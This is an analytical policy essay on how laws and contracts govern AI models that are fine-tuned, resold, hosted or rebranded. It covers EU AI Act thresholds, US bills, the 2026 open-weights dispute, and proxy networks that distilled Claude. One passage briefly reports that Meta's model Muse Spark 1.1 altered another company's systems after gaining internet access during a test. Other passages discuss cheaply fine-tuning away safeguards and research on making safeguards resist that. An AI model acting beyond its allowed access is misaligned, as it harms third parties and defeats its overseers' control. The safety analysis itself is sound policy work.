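The AI Act gives open-source developers some relief at both the system and model levels. Article 2 exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, but Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024), a law firm's guide for open-source projects, calls the exemption surprisingly limited. It does not cover high-risk systems or the practices that Article 5 bans. A summary from the open-source law conference EOLE adds that the exemption does not cover systems with transparency duties under Article 50, such as chatbots and deepfake tools.

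One reason to leave banned practices out of the exemption is that an employer could otherwise escape the ban by replacing a paid tool with a free one. A licence sets the terms on which people may copy and alter software, but it makes no difference to a worker whose face the software analyses.

For general-purpose models, the Act excuses open-source providers from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for firms that build on the model. Open-source providers outside the EU also do not have to appoint a representative there. All open-source providers must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data.

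To qualify under the Commission's guidelines, a developer must publish information about the model's architecture and use as well as its weights, and must not monetise the model, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The licence must also be open. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, a model is disqualified if, for example, its licence limits it to research or non-commercial use, or requires an extra licence once a product has more than a certain number of users.

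Providers of models with systemic risk cannot use these exemptions. Publishing a model's weights can replace some paperwork, because outsiders can then examine the model. But it does not reduce the model's ability to attack a network, and it leaves the developer unable to intervene later. If anything, this strengthens the case for testing such a model before publishing it.

The exclusion can miss capable open models, because the Act presumes systemic risk only above 10^25 operations of training compute. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10^24 operations, little more than half the threshold, to train Kimi K2.5, which it released in January 2026. Yet the model scored 148 on Epoch AI's capability index, close to the 150 of OpenAI's GPT-5, for which Epoch AI gives a speculative estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 operations. An open model like Kimi K2.5 could keep the exemptions if its licence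 and commercial terms qualified, unless the Commission designated it as a systemic risk. Newer open models may well have exceeded the threshold.

### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's reply

The American dispute grew out of the success of Chinese open models. In July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could sanction foreign developers for "stealing" from American companies through distillation. Reports suggested officials might also ban American companies from using Chinese open models.

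On 24 July a group of technology companies answered with a letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The first signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Palantir. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, even though they offer mostly closed models. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories by 2 August, including Amazon, the start-up investor Y Combinator and the Linux Foundation. Many of these companies sell chips, hosting or software that people use with open models, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome.

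The signatories argue that open weights make AI cheaper, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They concede that a developer cannot control weights after release, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They respond that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They add that closed models can also fail or be hacked, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They ask policymakers to avoid premature restrictions and to tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms".

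That last request makes sense for ordinary harms, which a regulator can correct as they appear, but much less sense for a model that might help someone cause a pandemic.

Anthropic did not sign. In his reply, Amodei denied that the company had ever sought a ban on open weights, and he described open models without dangerous capabilities as a public good. He called for three other measures:

- strict controls on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China
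- action against distillation on an industrial scale
- mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed

Amodei agrees with the signatories about competition and customer control, but disagrees that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example is biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence takes years to develop and distribute. He wants open models tested to find out how dangerous they are, and thinks new training methods may make them safer.

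Critics doubt that these measures are neutral. Anthropic sells only closed models, and controls on chips and distillation would slow some of its cheapest competitors. Masnick considers distillation a form of learning and rejects Bessent's description of it as theft. He finds the complaint hypocritical because the leading American laboratories also trained their models on other people's work. The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds the position defensible in principle, but notes that a wealthy laboratory can afford testing more easily than a small open-source team. Amodei's proposal partly addresses that concern, since it would apply only to highly capable models and he speaks favourably of exempting start-ups and universities that build weaker ones. It would still burden a small team that built a very capable model cheaply.

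The evidence on whether open weights help attackers or defenders more is mixed. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

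Research that Epoch AI published in October supports Papadatos. Firefox's developers publish security fixes in the browser's code before users receive the update. GLM-5.3, an open model, turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. An attacker with an open model could therefore reach users before the update did, even though the defenders had already found the flaw and written the fix.

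### Whether open models should face the same review

By September, Washington had debated a ban on open models and declined to impose one, according to Mozilla. The White House had also set up a voluntary programme to review advanced models for risk, but the programme reportedly excluded open models.

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, opposes a ban but calls it a mistake to exclude open-weight models from the review. One of his examples is Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1. During a security test, a testing company's error gave the model access to the internet, and it altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no sense in exempting the new model from testing merely because more people will be able to run it.

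Some people object that testing an open model is pointless because users can remove its safeguards in minutes. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, by fine-tuning or distilling them. This is true, but the comparison is weak because the developer of a closed model can notice such attempts and close the account. A better reply is that reviewers can test the open model without its safeguards and block its release if it is too dangerous in that state.

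Another objection is that nobody can enforce a decision to block an open model, because copies spread around the world in minutes. MacCarthy compares this to the argument that gun bans disarm only the law-abiding. He points out that most people get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which are subject to US law.

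MacCarthy's argument is strongest for the largest models, which need far more computing power than most people own, but it weakens as smaller models catch up. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before. A ban enforced through cloud companies might therefore keep a dangerous ability away from most people for about a year after it first appears, and after that an attacker could run a model with that ability on a home computer. MacCarthy accepts that foreign facilities remain a gap and proposes cooperation with China to close it.

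### Licences, bargains and export controls

Requiring a licence to publish weights raises a problem in the United States under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Courts are especially suspicious of laws that require government permission to publish. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects computer source code. Weights are a harder case because, unlike source code, which programmers write and read, they are billions of numbers produced by training and mean little to a human reader.

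In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system anyway. In other licensing cases, courts have looked for clear criteria, a quick decision and prompt judicial review. These would also help an open developer facing a slow regulator. But thorough testing is hard to do by a short deadline, and with open weights the regulator cannot finish it after release. A use ban largely avoids this problem because it restricts what an employer does to workers and leaves the developer free to publish.

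The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published in October 2026, proposes a bargain instead of a prohibition. The leading American laboratories want legal protection from antitrust law, known as a safe harbour, so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. In return, laboratories that used the safe harbour would have to release capable open models on a predictable schedule, after each model had passed an independent risk evaluation.

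The proposal would give developers an American alternative to Chinese models, which independent tests have found much easier to manipulate. Evaluation would also happen before release, when open-weight models need it. But laboratories that did not claim the safe harbour would have no obligations under the proposal, and Chinese developers could release models as before. A promised schedule might also pressure evaluators to approve a model on time.

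Export controls can reach further, and Khawam argues that they can still work at the right chokepoints. The weights of an open model are no longer a chokepoint, because anybody can copy them. Chips are more promising, since they are physical objects that only a few companies can make. Amodei argues that China cannot build stronger models than the United States without American chips, because its own chip production is limited. Chip controls therefore act as a crude capability limit on developers whom US law cannot bind directly.

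Chip controls have the same weakness as a compute threshold, because a developer with fewer chips can compensate with more efficient training or distillation. Kimi K2.5 came close to GPT-5 with less than a tenth of the estimated training compute. Chip controls may keep Chinese open models some months further behind, but they restrict dangerous and harmless models alike. Controls on access to hosted models are more selective in principle, though the June 2026 order cut off American customers as well as the foreign ones it targeted.

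## When fine-tuning makes a downstream firm the developer

A laboratory tests its model before release, but customers often use a version that someone else has trained further. In the staff-tool example, the software firm fine-tunes the laboratory's model, and the laboratory may never see the result. Legislators who want to limit dangerous abilities must therefore decide how to handle altered models. They can treat the software firm as the developer of the new version, hold the laboratory responsible for it, or leave the question of responsibility to general law.

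A great many people and firms are downstream modifiers, meaning that they alter a model someone else trained. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently altered versions of others. Microsoft's hosted service for OpenAI models, which lets customers modify them, grew from about 1,000 client organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of the year. Modifiers include students, hospitals and multinationals, and most of them presumably want something harmless, such as a model that knows medical vocabulary.

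### Adding ability and weakening safeguards

A modification can raise risk by making a model more capable or by weakening its safeguards. A security firm might train a model to find software flaws for engineers to repair, which would also make it better at attacks. Weakening safeguards makes a model's existing abilities easier to access without adding new ones. Williams and colleagues review research showing that modifiers can undo safeguards cheaply, and sometimes do so by accident.

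Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, and a regulator can account for this by testing the model without them before release. Fine-tuning can also add capabilities, which are harder to account for because they depend on data and techniques that the downstream firm chooses later.

Fine-tuning can produce large gains at low cost. Williams and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Davidson and others, which estimated how much extra training compute the original developer would have needed to match the improvement from each technique. Most of the techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in compute, and many to more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

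Suppose a developer trains a model with 4 × 10^24 operations, which is below the 10^25 at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A downstream firm then uses another 1% of that compute on a technique that improves the model's performance on some tasks as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would. On those tasks, the model now performs like one trained with 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the EU threshold, though its total is only 4.04 × 10^24. Some techniques, such as writing a program that coordinates several copies of a model, may need no further training.

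Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verified cases of a modification causing real harm. They suggest this is partly because it is hard to prove that the modification, and not the original model, caused the harm. So in 2025 the case for regulating modifiers was based mostly on the harm they could cause.

### Safeguards that resist fine-tuning

If safeguards could survive fine-tuning, a law could rely more on the original developer. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested one way to achieve this in *Deep Ignorance* (August 2025). They filtered text about biological threats out of the training data so that a model would never learn the subject, rather than training it to refuse questions. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, then tried to teach them the missing knowledge by fine-tuning.

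The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text. Safeguards that developers add after training had generally failed to withstand more than a few dozen steps. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in the models' unrelated abilities.

Three hundred million tokens is not much for a well-funded attacker, however. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, so the whole attack needed about

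6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^8) ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 operations.

That is far below the thresholds in any of the laws. Filtering clearly makes the knowledge harder to restore, but the experiment doesn't show how well it would withstand an attack a thousand times larger.

The filtered models could also use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. The models were small, so the result may not carry over to the largest ones. A regulator could reasonably ask for filtering before an open release of a model strong in biology, but not as the only precaution.

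### The EU's one-third rule

The preamble to the AI Act recognises that someone can fine-tune a general-purpose model into a new one, but the Act does not specify how much fine-tuning that takes. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models fill the gap with a test that works roughly as follows:

1. The original must be a general-purpose model. The usual indicator is more than 10^23 operations of training compute, together with an ability to generate language, images or video.
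2. The modification must significantly change the model's generality, its capabilities or its systemic risk.
3. The indicator of a significant change is that the modification used more than one third of the original model's training compute.
4. A modifier that cannot know or estimate the original figure uses one third of a legal threshold instead. The threshold is 10^25 operations if the original model has systemic risk, and 10^23 if it does not.

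If a firm uses 10^22 operations to fine-tune a model trained with 5 × 10^25, it uses 0.02% of the original compute. This is far below the threshold for becoming a provider, which is one third of the original compute, or about 1.7 × 10^25 operations. The firm would not become a provider under the fallback values either.

| What the modifier knows about the original | Compute above which it becomes a provider | How much larger the 10^22 fine-tune would have to be |
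| --- | --- | --- |
| It used 5 × 10^25 operations | 1.7 × 10^25 | About 1,700 times |
| It has systemic risk, but its compute is unknown | 3.3 × 10^24 | About 330 times |
| It has no systemic risk, and its compute is unknown | 3.3 × 10^22 | About 3.3 times |

Oddly, the fallback would make a firm a provider for a modification of 5 × 10^24 operations if the firm could not estimate the original model's compute, but not if it knew the figure.

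The rule's main weakness is that it uses the amount of compute behind a change to judge whether the change is significant. A fine-tune that used 1% of the original compute would need more than 33 times as much to reach the threshold, even if it doubled the model's success at breaking into networks. Weakening safeguards can take even less compute. Several firms could also modify a model in turn, each using 30% of the first version's compute, without any of them reaching the threshold.

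The European Commission deliberately set a high threshold so that most firms can build on existing models without taking on a provider's duties. This is sensible when a service like Microsoft's has 18,000 client organisations, because a low threshold would send regulators far too many documents about harmless changes. A firm that modifies a model and builds a product with it also keeps its duties for that product. If it fine-tunes a model to rank job applicants, the rules for high-risk systems will still apply to the result once they take effect.

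These other duties do not fill the gap for dangerous general abilities. The original provider must assess the systemic risks of its own model, including those that come from its use, but may know nothing about a particular modification. The modifier has no duty under the rules for general-purpose models to test the result. A second indicator based on the purpose of the training, such as improving a model's hacking ability, would catch some serious changes that take little compute. It would be harder to apply than a compute count, and a malicious modifier would still not come forward.

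The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission says it will always have to assess individual cases. A court could therefore decide that a modification that used little compute had significantly changed a model's systemic risk.

A modifier that crosses the threshold has lighter duties than the original provider. Suppose a firm spends 2 × 10^25 operations modifying the model in the example, which is 40% of the original compute. It has to document its changes and the new training data, but not the original training, which it may know little about. Because the altered model is above 10^25 operations, the firm should also expect the duties for models with systemic risk, including testing and incident reporting. Few firms could afford a modification of that size, and most of those that could are AI laboratories themselves.

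### Three ways to deal with modifiers

Williams and colleagues compare three policies: regulating modifiers directly, making the original developer reduce the risks of modification, and relying on existing liability law and voluntary guidance.

Direct regulation would put the duty on the party that made the change. A modifier might have to test its version for new dangerous abilities or report incidents. But many modifiers know too little about the underlying model to test it well, especially if they can only access it through a hosted service. Compliance is also hardest for small firms. Legislators could limit the duty to certain modifiers, ideally the few likely to raise the risk to an unacceptable level, but they would need a better way to identify them than compute alone.

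Regulating original developers rather than the firms that fine-tune their models would involve far fewer firms, and richer ones. A laboratory that offers fine-tuning on its own machines can inspect a customer's training data, test the altered model and refuse to run it. If it publishes the weights, it has to anticipate modifications before release. OpenAI tried to do this in 2025 with its gpt-oss models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al.) describes how, before the release, the company fine-tuned a model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The fine-tuned model was still weaker than OpenAI's closed model o3, which helped the company decide to publish.

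Such a test is much more informative than a test of the unmodified model, and a law could require it. But the test cannot cover techniques that nobody has invented yet. Williams and colleagues also warn that developers might forbid useful modifications to protect themselves, and that a regulator would have no direct power over a modifier who got past the developer's precautions.

Governments could keep regulation narrow by relying on liability law and guidance. They would clarify how tort law, which lets injured people claim compensation, applies to those who modify models, and publish advice on good practice. This could help honest firms that do not realise they are weakening a model's safeguards, but it would do little about someone who weakens them on purpose or who could never pay for the damage.

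Williams and colleagues recommend starting with guidance for both original developers and modifiers. They say that whenever a government regulates original developers, it should include some duties to reduce the risks from modification. It should also monitor modifiers, and add targeted duties for them if their changes can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

This order makes sense for hosted models, because the original developer can carry out most of the duties. It works less well for open weights, because the modifiers who worry regulators most are the least likely to comply. Duties on modifiers could still help with careless firms, but preventing deliberate misuse depends mostly on the original developer's decision whether to publish the weights.

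Some campaigners want much tougher liability rules. *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) is a model bill for state legislators under which victims of a catastrophe would not have to prove that the developer was careless. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2026), the campaign group behind the bill, a developer that publishes a model's weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from altered versions for five years after release.

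Under this bill, victims could claim the full amount from any frontier developer in the chain, and that developer could then recover a share from the others based on their part in causing the harm. For example, an altered model might cause $1 billion of damage, with a court blaming the modifier for 70% of it and both parties counting as frontier developers. If the modifier has only $20 million, the original developer pays $1 billion and recovers $20 million instead of $700 million. The rule protects victims from an insolvent modifier by shifting the loss to the original developer. Original developers would have a strong reason to test what modifiers could do with their models, but also a reason not to publish weights at all.

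### Modified models in US laws and bills

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have left most responsibility with the original developer. Zvi's *Guide to SB 1047* explains that a fine-tuned model would have counted as a "derivative" of the original unless the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. According to *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*, anyone who fine-tuned Meta's largest Llama 3 model with less compute could have left the safety question to Meta. Critics objected to this, and an article in Reason argued that developers would keep their models closed if they had to answer for other people's harmful modifications.

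For a model at SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations, the EU's one-third cutoff would be 3.3 × 10^25 operations, almost the same as California's cutoff for fine-tuning. Below these cutoffs, SB 1047 would have left the original developer responsible for the altered version, while under the EU's rule that version has no provider of its own.

Ball's 2025 draft statute takes the opposite approach to SB 1047 and treats anyone who fine-tunes a model, or otherwise substantially modifies its weights, as the developer of the result. This rule is easy to understand and doesn't require measuring compute, but it would make both a student and a large laboratory developers, so the statute's other conditions would have to distinguish between them.

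The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act adds the compute from any later "substantial modification" to the compute from the original training. If the total exceeds 10^26 operations, the modified model counts as a frontier model. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* describes an earlier federal draft with a similar count that includes fine-tuning. The fine-tune in the EU example would bring the total to only 5.001 × 10^25 operations, so the modified model would not count as a frontier model.

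A small fine-tune of a model that is already above 10^26 operations is a harder case. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), a frontier developer is any entity that has trained such a model, but it is unclear whether a firm that contributes the last 0.01% of the training has "trained" it. The answer would depend largely on how the new Commerce Department official defined a substantial modification, which the bill gave the official 180 days to do.

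If a small firm that modifies a model did count as a developer, it would have to publish a report on the altered model's capabilities and risks, and report critical safety incidents. It would not have to write a safety framework or undergo yearly audits, because those duties apply only to firms that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. California's SB 53 raises a similar question, but its heaviest duties also fall only on large firms, so the uncertainty matters less than it might seem.

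These texts treat one small modification very differently. In the table, a firm uses 10^22 operations to fine-tune a model that another company trained with 2 × 10^26.

| Text | Status | Who answers for the altered model? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU guidelines | Non-binding, in use | The modifier does not become a provider, because the line is 6.7 × 10^25 |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | The original developer |
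| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | Since revised | Depends on the definition of a substantial modification |
| Ball's draft statute | Proposal | The modifier, as developer of the new version |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill on catastrophic harm | Proposal | The original developer, for five years, if it published the weights and the harm was foreseeable |

A different model bill, on product liability, defines a frontier model partly by what it can do, "whether through initial design or subsequent fine-tuning", and does not count compute (Future of Life Institute, 2026). A modification that used little compute could therefore bring a model under the law if it made the model dangerous. But like any trigger based on ability, this one could discourage firms from testing their models.

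Critics of the SAFE AI Act have complained, as critics of SB 1047 did, that it would make laboratories responsible for versions of their models that other people fine-tune. The November announcement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs does not mention fine-tuned versions, so it neither supports nor refutes this complaint. It describes the legislative text as forthcoming and open to comment.

The complaint about the proposed liability for a developer's models is right if that liability covers every altered copy, but wrong if whoever modifies a model becomes the developer of the new version. The sponsors could settle this with a definition. A sensible one would hold the original developer responsible for dangers it could have found by fine-tuning the model itself before release, and the modifier responsible for dangers it added.

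### Why a use ban is largely unaffected

The EU's ban on reading workers' emotions applies whether the fine-tune used 10^15 operations or 10^25, and whether or not the software firm counts as the provider of a new model. If the firm fine-tunes a model to recognise anger and sells it for monitoring staff, both the firm and the employer who uses it are in breach.

Fine-tuning can make a use ban easier to enforce. Training pictures labelled "bored employee" and "hostile employee" are strong evidence of a developer's purpose, while a general-purpose model's ability to read faces proves little. Evidence from training data would help most under Texas's law, which requires proof of intent. The attorney general could, for example, cite a developer's fine-tuning of a model on messages written to encourage suicide.

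Fine-tuning can matter in borderline cases, because it affects what each seller should have foreseen. A laboratory has a better defence if its model could barely recognise emotions until another firm trained it to. An employer that points cameras at its staff to recognise their emotions has no such defence, because it chose that use.

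## Resale, hosting and rebranding

A model can pass through several companies without anyone training it further. In the staff-tool example, one company might resell access to the software, another might host the model, a reseller might sell the product under its own brand, and the employer might use a general assistant for a purpose its supplier never advertised. In all these cases, only responsibility for the finished system can move from one company to another. The laboratory remains the provider of the general-purpose model and keeps any duty to test it. The employer remains the deployer, so the EU's ban on reading workers' emotions still applies to it.

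| Transaction | Who answers for it before? | Who answers for it after? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A reseller passes on the tool under its original name | Software firm | Software firm, though the reseller must check the paperwork if the tool is high-risk |
| A cloud firm or model library hosts the model | Laboratory | Laboratory, though the host may have to act if it learns of something illegal |
| A reseller puts its own brand on a high-risk tool | Software firm | Reseller |
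| An employer makes a general assistant rank job applicants | The assistant's supplier | Employer |

Most of these rules concern high-risk systems, so they will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital rights groups, warns that systems already on the market by then may escape the full duties unless someone substantially modifies them. A new brand name is probably not a substantial modification, so resellers could keep selling old products.

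### Reselling access

Under the AI Act, a reseller that keeps the original brand is usually a distributor, meaning a company that makes a system available in the EU without being its provider or importer. An importer is an EU company that brings in a system carrying the name of a non-EU company.

Under the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, an importer of a high-risk system must verify that the provider has assessed it against the Act's requirements, written the technical documentation and appointed a representative in the EU. A distributor must check that the system comes with instructions and carries the CE marking, by which the provider declares compliance. Neither has to test the system. A distributor that has reason to think a system breaks the rules must stop selling it and ensure that someone corrects, withdraws or recalls the copies already sold.

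These duties leave out many resellers. The definitions of importer and distributor cover only AI systems, so a company that resells access to a model alone is neither. Because the checks apply only to high-risk systems, the seller of an ordinary AI office assistant does not have to find out who its customers are or what they want it for.

Article 5 is stricter because it also binds whoever supplies a banned system to a deployer for first use. A reseller that sells the mood-reading tool directly to the employer therefore appears to break the ban, even if the software firm put the product on the market. This supports Evans and Nance's broad reading of which sellers the ban covers.

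Resale can also delay warnings. An employer that identifies a serious incident with a high-risk system must tell the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the regulators. If the reseller has concealed where the system came from, the employer may be unable to reach the provider. The employer must then follow the reporting rules that normally bind the provider.

### Hosting by cloud firms and model libraries

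The AI Act does not change the liability rules for online intermediaries in the EU's Digital Services Act. Under those rules, a company that stores other people's material is generally not liable for illegal content unless it knows about the content and fails to act promptly. A model library such as Hugging Face can rely on this protection for much of what its users upload. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models also treat the developer that uploads a model, not the library, as the model's provider.

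The protection is less certain for a cloud firm that chooses a model, runs it and sells access from its own catalogue, because that firm does more than store files. "Hosting" covers both businesses, so a regulator would have to look at what each host does.

Hosting can make a capability limit harder to enforce by dividing the evidence of misuse between companies. If some customers reach the model through the laboratory and others through a cloud firm, each company sees only part of the traffic. Unless the two companies share information, a user the laboratory has banned may open an account with the cloud firm.

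### Rebranding a high-risk system

Under Article 25, a distributor, importer, deployer or any other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does one of the following:

- puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service
- substantially modifies such a system, and it remains high-risk
- changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk

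Suppose the reseller puts its own brand on a version of the software firm's tool that reads shoppers' emotions, which is a high-risk use. The reseller must then ensure that the tool meets the Act's requirements, and the software firm is no longer the provider of that version. Rebranding a product that only writes rotas and is not high-risk does not have this effect.

The company whose brand is on the software has these duties, even though it cannot repair the software, because the shop knows only that brand and a regulator needs somebody it can hold to account. The Act also lets the two firms allocate the duties differently by contract, so the software firm can keep doing the technical work.

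A modification is "substantial" if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. Replacing the part of the tool that analyses faces might qualify. The definition does not depend on computing power, unlike the EU's test for altered models.

### Giving a general tool a new purpose

If an employer buys a general office assistant and sets it up to rank job applicants, it changes the assistant's intended purpose and will probably become the provider of a high-risk system. The employer would then have to assess and document the system, which is a lot of work for a personnel department that expected only to write a few instructions.

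A reseller can become a provider in the same way, by advertising the assistant as a recruitment tool. The model and software are unchanged, but the new purpose brings risks that the original supplier may not have assessed.

If the employer uses the assistant to read workers' emotions from their faces, becoming the provider does not make that use lawful. The Act lets providers sell high-risk systems that meet its requirements, but it bans this use, and meeting those requirements does not lift the ban.

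### The 2026 rules on cooperation

A company that becomes a provider under Article 25 often needs help from the original provider. The Act already required the original provider to cooperate, and the July 2026 amendments specify that this includes supplying enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an alert from the law firm A&O Shearman, the new provisions on cooperation and written agreements first appeared in the final compromise and were not in any institution's earlier negotiating position.

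The duty has a large exception. It does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. This is fair to a provider whose customer ignored its terms, but it gives every cautious provider a reason to include such a ban, and the new provider may then get no help.

A separate rule requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each company that supplies a part of it, stating what information, access and assistance the supplier will give. The amended rule names AI models, so the software firm would need such an agreement with the laboratory. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported during the talks that parliamentary officials had provisionally agreed to extend cooperation duties to providers of general-purpose models and to make breaches punishable.

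CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a think-tank paper, explains that the written agreement between a supplier and the provider of a high-risk system should enable the provider to comply fully with the Act. The Act exempts suppliers of open-source tools from this agreement, but not suppliers of open-source general-purpose models. Read literally, this requires a laboratory that publishes its model weights to have an agreement with every firm that builds a high-risk system on them, though it may not know who those firms are.

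### When a developer excludes the EU

Suppose a laboratory decides that complying with the EU's rules is not worth the cost, and clearly states that nobody may distribute or use its model in the EU or build it into products for sale there. If the software firm builds the model into the staff tool anyway and sells the tool in France, the firm counts as the provider of both the model and the tool under the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models.

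The software firm would then have to document training that another company carried out and, if the model had systemic risk, test the model and reduce the risks. A firm with only hosted access cannot do most of this, so in practice it should choose another model. A laboratory that has no European customers but has not clearly excluded the EU can still count as the model's provider when another firm brings the model into the EU in its own product.

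Withholding a model from the EU also does little to prevent harms that cross borders. Someone in another country can use the model to attack a French hospital's network, and the laboratory will not have tested it under EU law. A use ban depends less on where the model is sold. If the employer sends its meeting videos to a contractor outside the EU and receives mood reports, the Act covers the contractor too, because its system's output is used in the EU.

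### What contracts can and cannot do

Laboratories also restrict use by contract. Anthropic's terms for schools require customers and their users to follow the company's usage policy and its policy on supported countries. An older set of Anthropic's commercial terms forbids customers from training competing models without approval or helping anyone else do so. Lawyers call a term that a buyer must pass on to its own customers a flow-down term.

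In the staff-tool example, the laboratory's contract with the software firm could forbid emotion recognition at work and require the firm to put the same term in its own contracts. The reseller would then have to pass the term on to the employer. If one seller leaves it out, the employer will not have agreed to it. Even if nine out of ten sellers pass the term on, it will remain in the contracts through three sales only about 73% of the time.

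A contract generally binds only the parties to it. If the employer breaks the rule, the laboratory usually cannot sue the employer, whose contract is with the software firm that resells the model. The laboratory can close the software firm's account, but that also cuts off all the firm's other customers. The workers are not parties to any of these contracts either. A statutory ban applies to the employer regardless of which contracts it has signed.

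Some terms restrict customers based on who owns them. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) acknowledges that businesses from restricted countries, including China, still reached the company's services through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic therefore barred any business in which companies based in those countries hold a majority stake, whether directly or through other firms, regardless of where the business itself operates. The rule formally closes this loophole, but to enforce it a seller has to find out who owns its customers, and those with the most to hide will not volunteer that information.

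Enforcement also costs the developer money. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) reports that these customers had broken the company's usage policies or commercial terms, and that Anthropic said tighter enforcement could affect its growth. The figure covers only the customers Anthropic identified, and some of them may not have been resellers.

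### How proxy sellers got round Anthropic's restrictions

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes the best-documented case of resale defeating a developer's restrictions. The company did not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. It said three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had nevertheless used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with Claude, collecting answers to train their own models. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000.

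Anthropic says the laboratories bought access from commercial proxy services, which ran large networks of fake accounts, both with Anthropic directly and on other companies' cloud platforms. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers.

Individual requests looked ordinary. Anthropic's example is a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which any business might send. The company says it recognised the campaigns because variations of such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts. It traced them to the laboratories through internet addresses, request data and information from other companies. In response, it built new detection tools, shared technical clues with other laboratories and cloud firms, and tightened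 checks on the types of account that fraudsters used most.

Those measures did not stop the practice. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters story, describes a letter in which Anthropic accused operators linked to the Chinese company Alibaba of a larger campaign between 22 April and 5 June, involving more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. Each account would have averaged about 26 exchanges a day, which would not be unusual for an office worker. In July, *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) relayed reports that Ant Group and ByteDance had also used overseas entities and cloud services to get round the restrictions.

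The accused companies have said little. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reported that none of the three laboratories had responded publicly by publication, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run *Global Times*, the industry researcher Tian Feng said that distillation is common in the industry and that the accusations are meant to hold China back.

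In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (Chinese Ministry of Commerce, 2026), the ministry said that the related American accusations over Kimi K3 lacked evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. Like Masnick, it also pointed to the short time between the American and Chinese releases.

Neither Tian's points nor the ministry's explain the false accounts. But Anthropic competes with the laboratories it accuses, and outsiders cannot check how it identified them. The evidence that the resale trade exists is stronger. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* describes an ordinary Beijing office building where, according to one occupant, six of about 30 tenants sold Chinese customers access to Claude and similar services.

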